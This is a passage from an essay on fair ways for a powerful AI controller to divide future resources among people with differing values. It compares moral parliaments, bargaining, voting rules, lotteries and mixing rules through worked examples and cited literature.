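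Suppose, as before, that the controller gives C a 60% chance of being right, although only two of the 100 people hold that view. If the controller allocates seats by credence and a simple majority decides, C's delegates could take all 100 units, and A's 90 members would lose even the 10 units that would satisfy them. If it allocates seats by number of adherents, A has the majority. A good new argument for C would immediately add to its seats under the first method, but under the second it would have to persuade people first.

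Nobody is wronged when an imaginary delegate for a moral theory loses a vote, or when the controller deceives that delegate about the voting rule. But when delegates represent real people, those people may have a complaint if their delegates lose, and a stronger one if somebody lied to the delegates.

The two kinds can be combined. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues suggest giving every participant the same number of delegates and letting those who are unsure divide theirs between views. If each participant had two delegates, someone torn between two views would send one for each, while everyone else would send both for the view they hold. This would suit a controller that wants to represent people equally, since many people hold more than one value system.

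### What the procedure leaves open

Calling a method a parliament specifies very little about how it makes decisions. Newberry and Ord show that even the main rival approaches to moral uncertainty are parliaments with unusual rules. Following the most likely theory amounts to giving the largest party absolute power. Maximising expected choiceworthiness amounts to having each delegate score every option and adding up the scores, with no negotiation or strategic voting. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the moral parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

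*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* offers a principle for choosing among voting rules, called Proportional Say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence and not on the scale it uses to measure value. This narrows the choice, but several voting rules satisfy the principle.

The running example shows how much the remaining details matter. Suppose seats follow head count, so A has 90 delegates, B has 8 and C has 2, and the fallback is a random dictatorship. Without a deal, A can expect a score of 90, B 8 and C 2. If the delegates bargain over everything at once using the weighted Nash formula, A scores 100, B about 73 and C about 40. About 57 units go to the mixed use and 33 to B's own use.

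The parliament could instead split the motion in two, first giving A its 10 units and then allocating the other 90 in a separate motion on which A's delegates abstain. A lottery among the ten remaining delegates would give B an expected 72 and C an expected 18. B has much less to gain from a deal than before, and the same formula now gives B about 80 and C about 23, so splitting the motion leaves C 17 points worse off.

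The order of votes can matter just as much. Suppose three equal blocs rank three plans for a region of space:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nature reserve | City | Observatory |
| 2 | City | Observatory | Nature reserve |
| 3 | Observatory | Nature reserve | City |

Two of the three blocs prefer the reserve to the city, two prefer the city to the observatory, and two prefer the observatory to the reserve. Suppose the parliament votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third. If the delegates vote sincerely, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

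Newberry and Ord regard such cycles as a major theoretical defect, but also as almost unavoidable for an approach that avoids fanaticism. Settling everything in one decision would prevent the cycles but, as with the Nash bargain, only a controller could realistically do so. Newberry and Ord recommend that individuals convene the parliament only where common sense suggests it.

The controller must also decide what the delegates know. Bostrom's trick works only while they believe in the lottery, because a majority that learned the truth would stop making concessions. Newberry and Ord say that real politicians would eventually see through the deception, and that only imaginary delegates can simply be assumed not to know. They suggest the same device against strategic voting. A controller that consults living people, or publishes its rules in advance, can't rely on such ignorance.

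The remaining choice, perhaps the most important for small minorities, is whether to allow side deals. Suppose that, before the general bargain, A and B agree to vote together for a plan that gives A 10 units and B 90. C now has only its own 2% chance of winning. If all three then bargain from that position, A still gets 100 points, but B gets about 89 and C about 2. A loses nothing from the pact, so B could probably win A's support with a small favour. C's 40 points in the original bargain therefore depended on a rule that everybody negotiates together.

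A parliament without any deals does badly too. Suppose two equal blocs use proportional chances voting. Each bloc's favourite option is worth 100 to itself and 0 to the other bloc, and a compromise is worth 70 to both. If both vote for the compromise, each gets 70. If one secretly votes for its own favourite, that option has a 50% chance of winning, so that bloc expects 85 and the other expects 35. If both do this, each expects 50. Proportional chances voting therefore gives both blocs a reason to agree on the compromise, but someone still has to enforce the agreement.

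*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) describes a voting method called MaxParC. Each voter controls an equal share of the winning probability and can offer, on the ballot, to move it from their favourite to a compromise. The offer takes effect only if enough others do the same, so nobody can benefit from the compromise while keeping their own share for their favourite.

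Suppose three factions with 55%, 25% and 20% of the votes each have a favourite that the others dislike. The two larger factions also like a compromise almost as much as their own favourites. Under MaxParC, the compromise has an 80% chance of winning and the smallest faction's favourite has a 20% chance. If all three factions also like another option nearly as much as their favourites, that option is certain to win. Heitzig and colleagues find the same result for the Nash lottery, which applies the Nash formula to chances of winning. They show that both results can survive strategic voting, whereas majority rule would give the largest faction its favourite every time.

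### Majority rule

Heitzig and colleagues point out that giving groups seats in proportion to their numbers doesn't give them proportional power. Even a satiable majority, which needs few resources and could leave the rest to others, can forbid things that a minority values highly. Forethought adds that people may vote to signal loyalty to their group instead of on the merits.

In the running example so far, people don't mind what others do with their resources. Suppose instead that A's members slightly dislike both C's preferred use and the mixed use, so that the existence of either would lower A's score by half a point. Under majority rule, A's 90 delegates ban both. B gets the other 90 units for its own use, and C gets nothing. The ban saves A half a point but deprives C of the 40 points that the bargain would have given it.

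Under proportional chances voting, A would have reason to drop the ban. Even if B votes with A, C's two delegates have a 2% chance of winning and taking everything. Removing that risk is worth 2 points to A, which would lose only half a point by tolerating the mixed use. If A's members disliked the mixed use by more than about 2 points, the risk from C's votes would no longer be enough reason to drop the ban.

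| Procedure, with seats by head count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bargain over everything | 100 | 73 | 40 |
| A's units settled first, the rest later | 100 | 80 | 23 |
| A and B make a pact before the bargain | 100 | 89 | 2 |
| A's majority bans C's use and the mixed use | 100 | 90 | 0 |

The table leaves out A's half point. Banning only C's own use would lower C's score by about one point, because it would make C's fallback slightly worse. The effect is small because the bargain doesn't put any units into that use.

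A controller shouldn't expect a majority to give up majority rule voluntarily. Heitzig and colleagues ran an experiment in which people recruited online chose between MaxParC and plurality voting for allocating money. A sizable fraction preferred MaxParC, but people in the majority strongly preferred majoritarian voting. So the controller would do better to choose the voting rule than to let the parliament vote on it. In the group's simulations, the proportional methods achieved about as much total welfare as common voting methods. However, the researchers recommend the proportional methods for frequent decisions of modest importance, and dividing the universe would be a rare decision of great importance.

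### How the voting rule changes real allocations

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a Moral Parliament Tool that applies different decision rules to the same delegates. Each worldview has numerical weights for factors such as which creatures matter, how much future people count and how much risk is acceptable. Each project has a profile of whom it helps and how much. The tool uses these to score every project under every worldview, and the user picks a rule for turning the scores into a budget.

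In one test, the team modelled the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% of respondents identified with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. The team gave two-thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarian, a quarter of whom cared only about reducing suffering. The parliament had to divide money among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophe prevention.

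| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Follow the most popular worldview | Projects against global catastrophes |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI projects |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Something in every cause, but little for standard global health projects |
| Proportional budgets, with or without bargaining | The widest spread of all |

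The delegates and projects were the same in all these rows. Changing the facts can matter as much as changing the rule. The tool includes an imaginary charity, the Cassandra Fund, which raises public awareness of existential threats. In a parliament with every worldview equally represented, it did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the team made its potential benefits ten times larger, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not.

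Clatterbuck and colleagues adapted the tool to represent stakeholders in healthcare decisions. Six hypothetical people with different worldviews had to divide a government grant among five COVID-19 projects. Approval voting split the money between vaccine research and vaccine outreach, an allocation that only three of the six approved. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gave everything to vaccine research, because two of the six favoured it so strongly. When each person controlled a sixth of the budget, those two controlled only a third of it. A rule that protects the least satisfied person spread the budget almost evenly over all five projects.

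A minority with extreme values can have a great deal of influence or almost none, depending on the decision rule. Rethink Priorities gives the example of people who think that no gain in income could justify losing a life. They have almost no influence if the decision follows the median view, but they could have a large effect on the whole budget under approval voting or expected choiceworthiness.

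The tool tests rules for combining scores more than it tests negotiation, since its delegates don't invent compromises, make pacts or break promises. Clatterbuck and colleagues also note that the tool may misrepresent views with absolute prohibitions, because it treats each consideration as adding to or subtracting from a total. A controller's parliament would have to represent such views properly, because the people who hold them may care more about what the parliament forbids than about what it funds.

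### A joint superintelligence for the United States and China

A moral parliament could also operate inside an AI system that rival powers build together. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) suggests a different deal, in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise win control. Each would keep its own system. Forethought thinks even two systems might allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade, whereas a single autocrat could impose narrow values that nobody could escape.

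In the online discussion of Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the commenter OscarD argued for two countries jointly building one superintelligence instead of each building its own. Each country would have some influence in the superintelligence's moral parliament. OscarD worried that two powers expanding into space might fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race to claim them, and thought moral trade would be easier within one agent than between two.

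Much of this follows from the advantages of a joint plan over private holdings. A single agent can choose a mixed use of resources directly and has no other party to monitor or threaten. Two states also lack a higher authority to appeal to if one cheats. OscarD added that any resource-sharing treaty might need a jointly trusted AI to enforce it anyway.

But putting both sides inside one agent moves the difficulty to its design. Before building it, the countries would have to agree on the seats, the agenda and the fallback, and they would have to trust that nobody had secretly biased it. If each had half the seats, majority votes would deadlock whenever they disagreed. If the system failed or turned out to favour one side, there would be no second system to compare it with or switch to. A parliament of two governments would also leave out the rest of the world, and Americans and Chinese who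 disagree with their governments.

OscarD preferred a more ambitious version, in which the countries would agree on some core moral principles or on a process of reflection. They would train the system on a moral curriculum that included plenty of Western and Chinese texts, then let it act as it saw fit. This would replace a parliament representing two countries with one agent's judgment about what is right. Each government presumably believes that an unbiased education would lead the system towards its own outlook, whether liberalism or socialism with Chinese characteristics, so each would expect to do well. They can't both be right, and whichever first suspected that it was wrong would have a reason to pull out during training.

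Another commenter, Will Aldred, saw a further advantage in presenting a united front to any alien civilisation. He thought it more likely than not that military power grows more than proportionally with resources, which would make one large bloc stronger than two separate blocs half its size.

Michael Dickens objected to building the system at all. If the two countries trusted each other enough to cooperate on superintelligence, he would much rather they agreed not to build it until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely. He thought a global agreement about what an aligned superintelligence should do would be good to have after that, but that work on international cooperation today should aim at not building one. OscarD had said that the benefits of a joint project would include slower AI progress and more spending on safety, and conceded that the proposal was far outside what is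 politically thinkable now.

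## Lotteries

A controller that doesn't trust itself to run a fair bargain or parliament could draw lots instead. People already sometimes settle hard choices this way. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1988) gives the examples of a divorcing couple who agree to toss a coin for custody of their children and hospital administrators who allocate kidneys by lottery. Much depends on who is entered in the draw and how much each winner gets.

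### Four ways to draw

In the simplest lottery, the controller picks one person at random and uses all the resources as that person wants. This is a random dictatorship, mentioned earlier as a possible fallback for a bargain. In the running example, each view's expected score (the average over many imagined repetitions) equals its percentage chance of winning, which is 90 for A, 8 for B and 2 for C.

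The controller could instead pick one value system at random, giving each the same chance regardless of how many people hold it. A, B and C would then each have an expected allocation of 33.3. The controller would still have to decide what counts as one value system.

Another lottery holds a separate draw for each unit of resources. With 100 draws weighted by head count, A's members win about 90 units and are practically certain to win the 10 they need, so A scores 100. B can expect 8 and C can expect 2, the same as if every person received an equal share.

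The controller could also draw only among efficient outcomes. The single-winner lottery is inefficient when A wins, because 90 units sit idle. The controller could fix this by drawing names until nothing is left. If one of A's members comes up first, A takes 10 units, and the next winner from B or C takes the other 90. If the controller knows what A needs, it can set aside A's 10 units at the start and hold a draw between B and C, weighted by head count. B then has an 80% chance of winning the remaining 90 units, and C has a 20% chance.

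| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winner, by head count | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| One winner, by value system | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| A separate draw for each unit, by head count | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| Names drawn by head count until nothing is left | 90 | 73 | 18 |
| 10 units for A, then a draw between B and C by head count | 100 | 72 | 18 |
| For comparison: the Nash bargain weighted by head count | 100 | 72 | 42 |

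The last two rows differ only in C's score, and the difference comes entirely from mixed use. Whoever wins the draw puts all 90 units to its own preferred use. The bargain puts 60 units to mixed use, which gives B and C 42 points each, and the other 30 to B's own use. B's total is 72, the same as it expects from the draw, but C gets 42 instead of an expected 18. Every possible result of the draw is efficient, but agreeing on a plan beforehand would give C a much higher expected score without lowering B's. They couldn't make this deal after the draw, because the loser would have nothing to offer the winner.

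### Many small draws

The more draws there are, the closer the result tends to be to proportional shares. A view with probability *p* of winning each of *n* equal parcels wins a fraction *p* of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 parcels, C wins 2 units on average but has a 13% chance of winning none. If the controller cuts each unit into 1,000 parcels, C wins between 1.9 and 2.1 units about 98% of the time.

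The more people there are, the more finely the controller would need to divide space. If the controller drew one of 8.3 billion names for each of the 116 million galaxies that probes could reach at half the speed of light, more than 98% of people would win nothing. If it drew a name for each of 10^18 stars, people would win an average of about 120 million stars each, and almost certainly nobody's total would differ from the average by more than 0.1%.

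A lottery for each star and galaxy would scatter a person's winnings across space. The AI company Opper published a discussion in which six AI models considered what they would do with an equal chance of owning each one. Some compared the tickets to an index fund, but several pointed out that a person's stars would be far apart. Four of the six favoured pooling tickets in a trust, though this isn't evidence of what people would choose. Owners who wanted neighbouring stars would have to trade for them, whereas a controller that divided space directly could give everyone a single region.

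### What a draw spares the controller

To draw a single winner from all people, the controller needs only a list of names and the winner's instructions. It doesn't need negotiations, a disagreement point, a way to compare one view's gains with another's, or a theory of what deal the parties would have reached. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer 2025) cites a 1977 theorem by Allan Gibbard, which implies that random dictatorship is the only strategyproof voting rule that treats all voters alike and always selects an option that everyone ranks first when there is one. The better-scoring lotteries need more information. To reserve 10 units for A, the controller must know that A's values are satiable and how much would satisfy them.

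A draw also keeps bad reasons out of the decision. A controller that chose a winner on merit might favour its friends, perhaps without noticing. But people have to believe that the draw was random. In *Let them Eat Chances* (1996), Wasserman recounts that challengers disputed the US military draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970 because the birth dates clustered, which suggested that the lots were poorly mixed. Apparently nobody suspected cheating either time. People would be more suspicious of a draw for the universe's resources. Equal shares prevent favouritism just as well, and anyone can check them by counting.

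### Attitudes to risk

Bostrom and colleagues noted that most people would not risk control of their own life for a 10% chance of running ten lives. The same caution applies to shares of the future. An equal share is better for someone than an equal chance of everything if they value the share at more than 1/N of the whole, where N is the number of people. Anyone with satiable values would value it at far more than that. For example, if 8 billion people divided 10^18 stars equally, each would get about 120 million. Someone who found that share 90% as good as owning every star would, by exchanging it for a lottery ticket, reduce their expected value from 90% of the maximum to about one 8-billionth of it.

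Most of this loss doesn't show up in the running example, because A's members are satisfied if any one of them wins. If each of the 90 wanted only a good life for their own household, each would have a 1% chance of getting it, whereas equal shares would satisfy them all. A generous winner might look after everyone else, but they would all depend on one stranger's generosity.

People with linear values have less reason to object to a lottery, because they value a guaranteed share of, say, 10% of the resources no more than a 10% chance of getting everything. But even they can lose from a lottery if some resources are more useful to one side than to the other. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a paperclip maker that needs planets for their iron and carbon, and a rival that needs stars to power simulations of happy minds. If each is guaranteed a share, they can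 trade planets for stars, which they can't do after a single-winner draw.

A draw can also rule out a compromise that both sides would prefer. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to eliminate the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of controlling the future and scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so each expects 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some examples of everything and add robot animals and simulations that involve no suffering. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain.

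Neither side needs to dislike risk to prefer this deal, since 60 is more than the 50 each could expect from drawing lots. The gain arises because the two sides care most about different things. If the best available compromise were worth only 40 to each, both would do better to draw lots.

Some agents would prefer a lottery to a guaranteed share. Suppose an agent thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. With all available matter M, it could build a brain worth M². Half the matter would produce M²/4, while a 50% chance of all of it has an expected value of M²/2. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. *When should you use lotteries* (Roy, 2020) applies the same logic to a single person whose different values compete for time. If each additional hour on a project is worth more than the last, a lottery for a large block of time might serve the person's values better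 than giving each a small amount.

People who want to gamble could pool their equal shares and draw for the total while everybody else kept theirs, so the controller wouldn't need to hold a lottery for everyone. Turning a universal lottery back into equal shares would be much harder, because billions of people would have to agree in advance to divide the winnings.

### Equal chances and equal shares

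Philosophers disagree about why lotteries are fair but largely agree about when to use them. Spiekermann (2021) explains in *Good reasons for losers* that there must be more claims than goods to satisfy them, and that dividing the good must be impossible or too damaging. A kidney meets both conditions, but galaxies can be divided without that damage, so the usual case for a lottery doesn't cover most of what a controller would allocate. It might cover a unique holy site, or a rule that has to apply everywhere or nowhere.

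Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager argue that a lottery divides an indivisible good by giving each claimant an equal chance of getting it. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, likewise treats an equal chance as a substitute for satisfying an equal claim. If a chance of a good were equivalent to a share of it, a one-in-a-hundred chance of everything would be as fair as a hundredth of everything.

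Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, replies that this isn't really division. Two people who cut a cake in half have nothing left to allocate, but if each gets a 50% chance of the cake instead, the whole cake still has to be allocated, and one of them will get all of it.

Piller defends the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means treating equal claims equally. A lottery treats people equally in its procedure but not in its result, so it is fairer than giving everything to one person the controller picks, and less fair than giving everyone the same amount. If a good can't be divided, the only way to treat people equally in both respects is to give it to nobody. Broome accepts that this would be perfectly fair, though often wrong because of the waste. Piller compares it to children who can't agree on a family outing and would rather stay at home than see a sibling win the draw.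 For most resources, a controller can avoid choosing between a lottery and waste by dividing them.

John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism implies that if it would be equally good for either of two people to receive something, tossing a coin between them is no better than just choosing one. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it is fair. A controller that only maximised a weighted sum of scores would have no reason to toss the coin.

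Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that a chance is a benefit. He imagines several hungry people and one can of food. Giving everyone a can opener before deciding who gets the can would not partly satisfy those who end up without food. In another example, somebody loses a coin toss for rescue, then hears that the authorities may annul it and hold a new draw with worse odds. The loser would welcome any new chance, and it would be strange for them to complain about losing the old 50% one. Henning also denies that a lottery is the only impartial method. A rescuer who can save only one of two people could pick whoever blinks next, without judging either life worth more.

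Henning is convincing about what happens after the draw. One person would control everything and about 8.3 billion would control nothing, and it is hard to see what good their equal chances would then do them. His defence of simply picking someone is less convincing when a controller does the picking, because few people would believe that it had chosen that person for no particular reason.

Bostrom and colleagues similarly contrast fair odds with a fair result. If everybody put their name in an urn and took over the wealth of whoever they drew, the poor would gain on average. But people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to reduce inequality, not to have a few poor people swap places with the rich.

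### Unequal claims

When people's claims differ in strength, Broome suggests giving each person a chance proportional to the strength of their claim. Brad Hooker objects with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If the life is a thousand times as important as the finger, a proportional lottery gives the second person roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving the medicine to the first person without a lottery.

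Piller agrees when claims are very unequal, and argues that Broome's theory gives the same answer. When claims are nearly equal, he finds a weighted lottery reasonable. For example, two people finish a job early and only one can go home, but one did slightly more of the work. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014) object in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths* that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate.

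A controller would not need exact weights to recognise the extreme cases. Someone who needs food has a much stronger claim than someone who wants another galaxy. The controller should meet that need before holding any draw, as it does when it reserves A's 10 units in the running example.

### What the losers can be told

Spiekermann thinks that whoever runs a lottery owes the losers a reason to accept the result, and that a good reason is that they could easily have won. This is true of a coin toss, since the slightest disturbance would have changed the outcome. If the allocator instead favours whoever was conceived on an even date, the odds may be the same, but on Spiekermann's view the losers could not easily have won, because a loser conceived on another day would almost certainly have had different genes and so been a different person.

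Old lottery numbers from university admissions would be only slightly better than birth dates. With a different number, the loser might have studied in another city, made different friends and become quite a different person. This suggests that a controller should hold a fresh draw instead of relying on facts about people's pasts.

Spiekermann uses "easily" to mean that a small change would have reversed the result, not that the loser had a high chance of winning. So the reason could apply even at odds of one in 8.3 billion, though it probably wouldn't comfort most losers much. The reason doesn't apply to people born later. Most of them would never have existed if somebody else had won, so nobody could truthfully tell them that they might have won.

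### The risk of a terrible winner

A lottery that gives everyone a chance also gives the cruellest participant a chance. Lederer cites a 2002 result by Jean-Pierre Benoît that every strategyproof voting rule has some chance of selecting an option that all voters but one rank last.

Suppose one of A's 90 members is replaced by a sadist who would fill all 100 units with suffering. If the other 99 people consider this as bad as their own best outcome is good, they score it at −100, and the 1% chance of it lowers their expected scores by 1 point. If they consider it a hundred times as bad, the same 1% chance lowers their expected scores by 100 points, more than even A stood to gain from the draw. Drawing by value system makes this much worse, because the sadist's view would have a 25% chance of winning against A, B and C.

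Holding a separate draw for each unit doesn't change the expected amount of suffering, but it changes the risk. The sadist would probably win only a unit or so, and would be extremely unlikely to win everything. Yet the chance of the sadist winning at least one unit is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the units get smaller. People should prefer many draws if they most fear losing the whole future, and a single draw if they care most that no place run by the sadist exists.

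The controller could let people veto outcomes before the draw. Giving every individual a veto would go too far, because anyone could then rule out everything except their own favourite. Requiring 89 objectors for a veto would stop the sadist, but it would also let A's remaining 89 members ban anything they disliked even slightly.

A better rule would count an objection only if the objector thought the outcome worse than leaving the resources unused. The sadist would lose a 1% chance of winning, while B and C might lose nothing. The rule could still exclude some sincere and well-meaning views. Someone who wanted to fill galaxies with wilderness might lose their chance if enough people believed the animals' suffering made this worse than empty space.

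Lederer proposes a different restriction, under which an option wins outright if all but *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise the controller draws a voter at random. Setting *k* at 11 would let A's 89 members decide, which would exclude B and C as well as the sadist. The rule is guaranteed to be strategyproof only for voters who prefer their first choice to their second at least *k* times as strongly as they prefer their second to their last. If people's favourite futures varied widely, no option would reach the threshold, and the sadist would have the same chance as before.

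Guaranteeing a minimum reduces other groups' expected shares much less than it may seem. In the original example, suppose the controller reserves 10 units for A but lets A's members stay in the draw for the rest. A's score rises from 90 to 100, while B's expected score falls from 8 to 7.2 and C's from 2 to 1.8. If ordinary wants took 0.01% of all resources, B and C would lose 0.01% of what they expected. And if A's members gave up tickets they had no use for, B and C would expect 72 and 18. The guarantee protects existing people from a winner who doesn't care about them, but a sadist who won could still use the remaining resources to create new victims, so the controller would also need to ban that.

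## What each rule rewards, and how it can be gamed

Every rule can be gamed in some way. For example, a single lottery among people gives nobody a reason to lie about what they value, but it does give them a reason to create more people who agree with them.

### Conduct before the division

A controller could allocate resources by what people owned beforehand, by head count, by which uses would produce the most value, or by what people had done for others. Each rule would reward different conduct.

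Dividing resources according to prior ownership or power rewards people for racing to control AI, even if they neglect safety to do so. This division would also happen by default if existing property rights continued and AI's profits went to its owners.

Giving every person an equal share rewards spreading one's ideals or creating people who share them. Conversion is particularly easy in the running example. If C persuades one of A's 90 members to change sides, C's score rises from 2 to 3, and A still scores 100. A convert won by propaganda counts as much as one won by good arguments. Defenders reply that there may be too little time before the transition for this to matter, and that people could agree not to compete in this way. A lack of time would limit having children more than persuasion, since one AI system can talk to millions of people at once.

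A controller could instead ignore existing people's claims and use all resources in whatever way produces the most value. This would remove the incentive to seize AI systems or multiply, but also any incentive to behave well. Existing humans are probably not the most valuable use of the matter and energy they need, so anyone who expected the controller to replace them with happier minds could fear it and would have a reason to stop it from taking over.

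Rewarding past contributions seems to create the best incentives, since people would gain by helping others and by making AI safer. But those who did the most good before the transition might not use galaxies well afterwards. More seriously, the reward encourages reckless attempts to be the person who saves the world.

Suppose someone can try to build a safe superintelligence, with a 10% chance of saving the world and a 90% chance that everyone dies. If they step aside for a more careful group, there is a 15% chance that somebody else saves the world and an 85% chance that everyone dies. Stepping aside is better for everyone else. But the controller can only give rewards in futures where people survive, so a failed attempt never reduces anybody's reward. If the person who saves the world gets *S* times an ordinary share, going ahead is worth 0.10 × *S* ordinary shares on average, and stepping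 aside is worth 0.15. Someone who cares only about the size of their share will go ahead whenever *S* is more than 1.5. People with linear values would be the most tempted, since someone with modest wants should prefer the extra chance of survival to any increase in their share.

The controller could cap the reward. In this example the cap would have to be below 1.5 ordinary shares, which might be too little to encourage real sacrifices. The controller could also judge people by the results they had good reason to expect, so that a reckless person who got lucky would receive less than a careful one who did not. It would then have to work out what each person knew and avoid giving extra credit for overconfidence.

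Another proposal starts everyone with one share and reduces it according to the damage they risked. Someone whose actions killed everybody in two-thirds of possible histories would keep a third of a share. Nobody's share could fall below zero, so the controller would never punish anyone by making them suffer. But an AI design that works in one history probably works in nearly all of them, so survivors might conclude that the builder had taken almost no risk, even if the builder had only a 20% chance of being right about the design. A small bonus for reasonable care, added to some other rule, looks safer than basing shares mainly on past contributions.

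### Why lying is hard to prevent

Gibbard's 1977 theorem singles out random dictatorship as strategyproof. However, the rule never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite, such as the mixed use in the running example.

If people may have any preferences at all, a strategyproof rule, meaning one that nobody can game by misreporting their preferences, must give up either efficiency or equal treatment. *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy* (Moulin, 2024) cites results by Gibbard and by Zhou (1990) that establish this. Efficiency here is judged by people's expected scores before any draw.

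Economists have therefore studied a simpler case, in which each person either likes or dislikes each possible use of resources, and their score is the percentage of resources that goes to uses they like. A mixing rule sets the percentage each use gets, based on everyone's likes. Giving everything to the most widely liked use is efficient and strategyproof, but it can leave a minority with nothing.

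In 2005, Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong proved that no mixing rule can be efficient and strategyproof and also guarantee each of *n* people a score of at least 1/*n*. Their theorem covers rules that treat all people alike and all uses alike, and it requires at least five people and 17 uses. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, give a short proof that needs only four uses. It works with preferences like these:

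| Person | Uses they like |
|---|---|
| Ana | Wilderness, temples |
| Bo | Wilderness, observatories |
| Cleo | Wilderness |
| Dan | Cities, temples |
| Eve | Wilderness, cities |

Suppose a rule is efficient, treats all people alike and all uses alike, and gives everyone a score above zero. If Eve is honest, exchanging cities and temples in the table would only swap Ana and Eve, so the rule must give cities and temples equal amounts. Dan likes only these two uses and must score above zero, so both amounts are above zero. Since Eve doesn't like temples, she scores less than 100%.

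Now suppose Eve claims to like cities and observatories but not wilderness. Temples and observatories are now in matching positions, so they get equal amounts. If those amounts were above zero, the controller could move the temples' resources to wilderness and the observatories' resources to cities. According to people's reports, this would help Cleo and leave the other four as well off as before. An efficient rule must therefore give temples and observatories nothing. Everything goes to wilderness and cities, both of which Eve really likes, so lying raises her score to 100%.

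This proof assumes only that everyone gets something, which is a much weaker requirement than a fair share. In an earlier talk with the same title, Brandt, Brandl and colleagues (2021) showed that the conflict remains even if the rule may favour some people or some uses over others. With at least six people and four uses, no efficient, strategyproof rule gives everyone a positive score. This confirmed a conjecture from the 2005 paper. The group used a computer to find the proof, which goes through 386 sets of preferences. The theorem holds even if people lie only when lying would put all the resources into uses they like.

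### Asking people how much they want

These theorems apply to a joint plan, where everyone cares how all the resources are used. Honest answers are easier to get if people care only about the size of their own share, and each has one ideal amount and prefers amounts closer to it. The controller can then use the uniform rule, which means asking people how much they want and, if the requests exceed the total, giving everyone what they asked for up to a common limit. This rule is efficient and strategyproof, and people with the same preferences get the same amount.

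In the running example, A's 90 members would each ask for a ninth of a unit, and the other ten people would ask for as much as possible. The limit would be 9 units each, so A would score 100, B 72 and C 18. B and C would get the same scores on average from a draw for the 90 units, but here the scores are certain.

This works only if people can't sell what they get. If they can sell it for anything they value, A's members should also ask for as much as possible, and everyone gets one unit again. The uniform rule also can't put anything into mixed use, since people report only how much they want.

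The conflict returns if people's preferences are less regular, for example if someone wants either a small garden or a whole galaxy and has little use for anything in between. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) proves that if such preferences are allowed, no efficient and strategyproof rule can make everyone at least as satisfied as an equal share would.

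### Three ways to mix fairly

*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) compares three rules for joint plans. Each rule guarantees each of *n* people a score of at least 1/*n*, so none of the rules can be both efficient and strategyproof.

The conditional utilitarian rule assigns each person 1/*n* of the resources and spends that share on whichever use they like has the most supporters, splitting it equally among tied uses. It is similar to random dictatorship, except that people help others when they lose nothing by it. The egalitarian rule makes the lowest score as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The maximum Nash product rule is the Nash bargain with equal weights and a fallback score of zero for everyone.

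Eve's situation shows how they differ:

| Rule | Allocation if Eve is honest | Eve's score if honest | Eve's score if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional utilitarian | 80% wilderness, 10% cities, 10% temples | 90% | 80% |
| Egalitarian | 50% wilderness, 25% cities, 25% temples | 75% | 100% |
| Maximum Nash product | 74% wilderness, 13% cities, 13% temples | 87% | 100% |

The conditional utilitarian rule is strategyproof but not always efficient. If Eve's false claim were true, the rule would give 60% to wilderness, 20% to cities and 10% each to temples and observatories. Moving the temple and observatory shares into wilderness and cities would then help Cleo without hurting anyone.

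The egalitarian rule is efficient, but it doesn't account for how many people share the same preferences. If a thousand more people had exactly Dan's preferences, the allocation wouldn't change. This makes it useless to copy people, but anyone whose preferences are identical to another participant's also gains nothing by taking part. The other two rules guarantee a group of people with identical preferences a score at least as large as their share of the population, so a group that makes up 10% of the population scores at least 10%.

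The Nash rule is efficient and protects groups best. If all members of a group like at least one use in common, their average score is at least as large as their share of the population, even if they disagree about the other uses. No group could also do better for its members by taking its proportional share of the resources and using it however they agreed.

Under both efficient rules, people can gain from lies like Eve's. One remedy is to bar people from uses they claim to dislike. If Eve could not enjoy the wilderness after denying that she liked it, lying would give her only 50% under the egalitarian rule, less than the 75% she gets by being honest. Aziz and colleagues prove that this remedy always works for the egalitarian rule, but they found a 36-person counterexample for the Nash rule.

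A controller could use this remedy for parks and houses, but not for much of what people want from distant galaxies. As Forethought points out, once something that people value for moral reasons exists, everyone who wanted it benefits. Eve could still be glad that the wilderness existed even if the controller kept her out of it.

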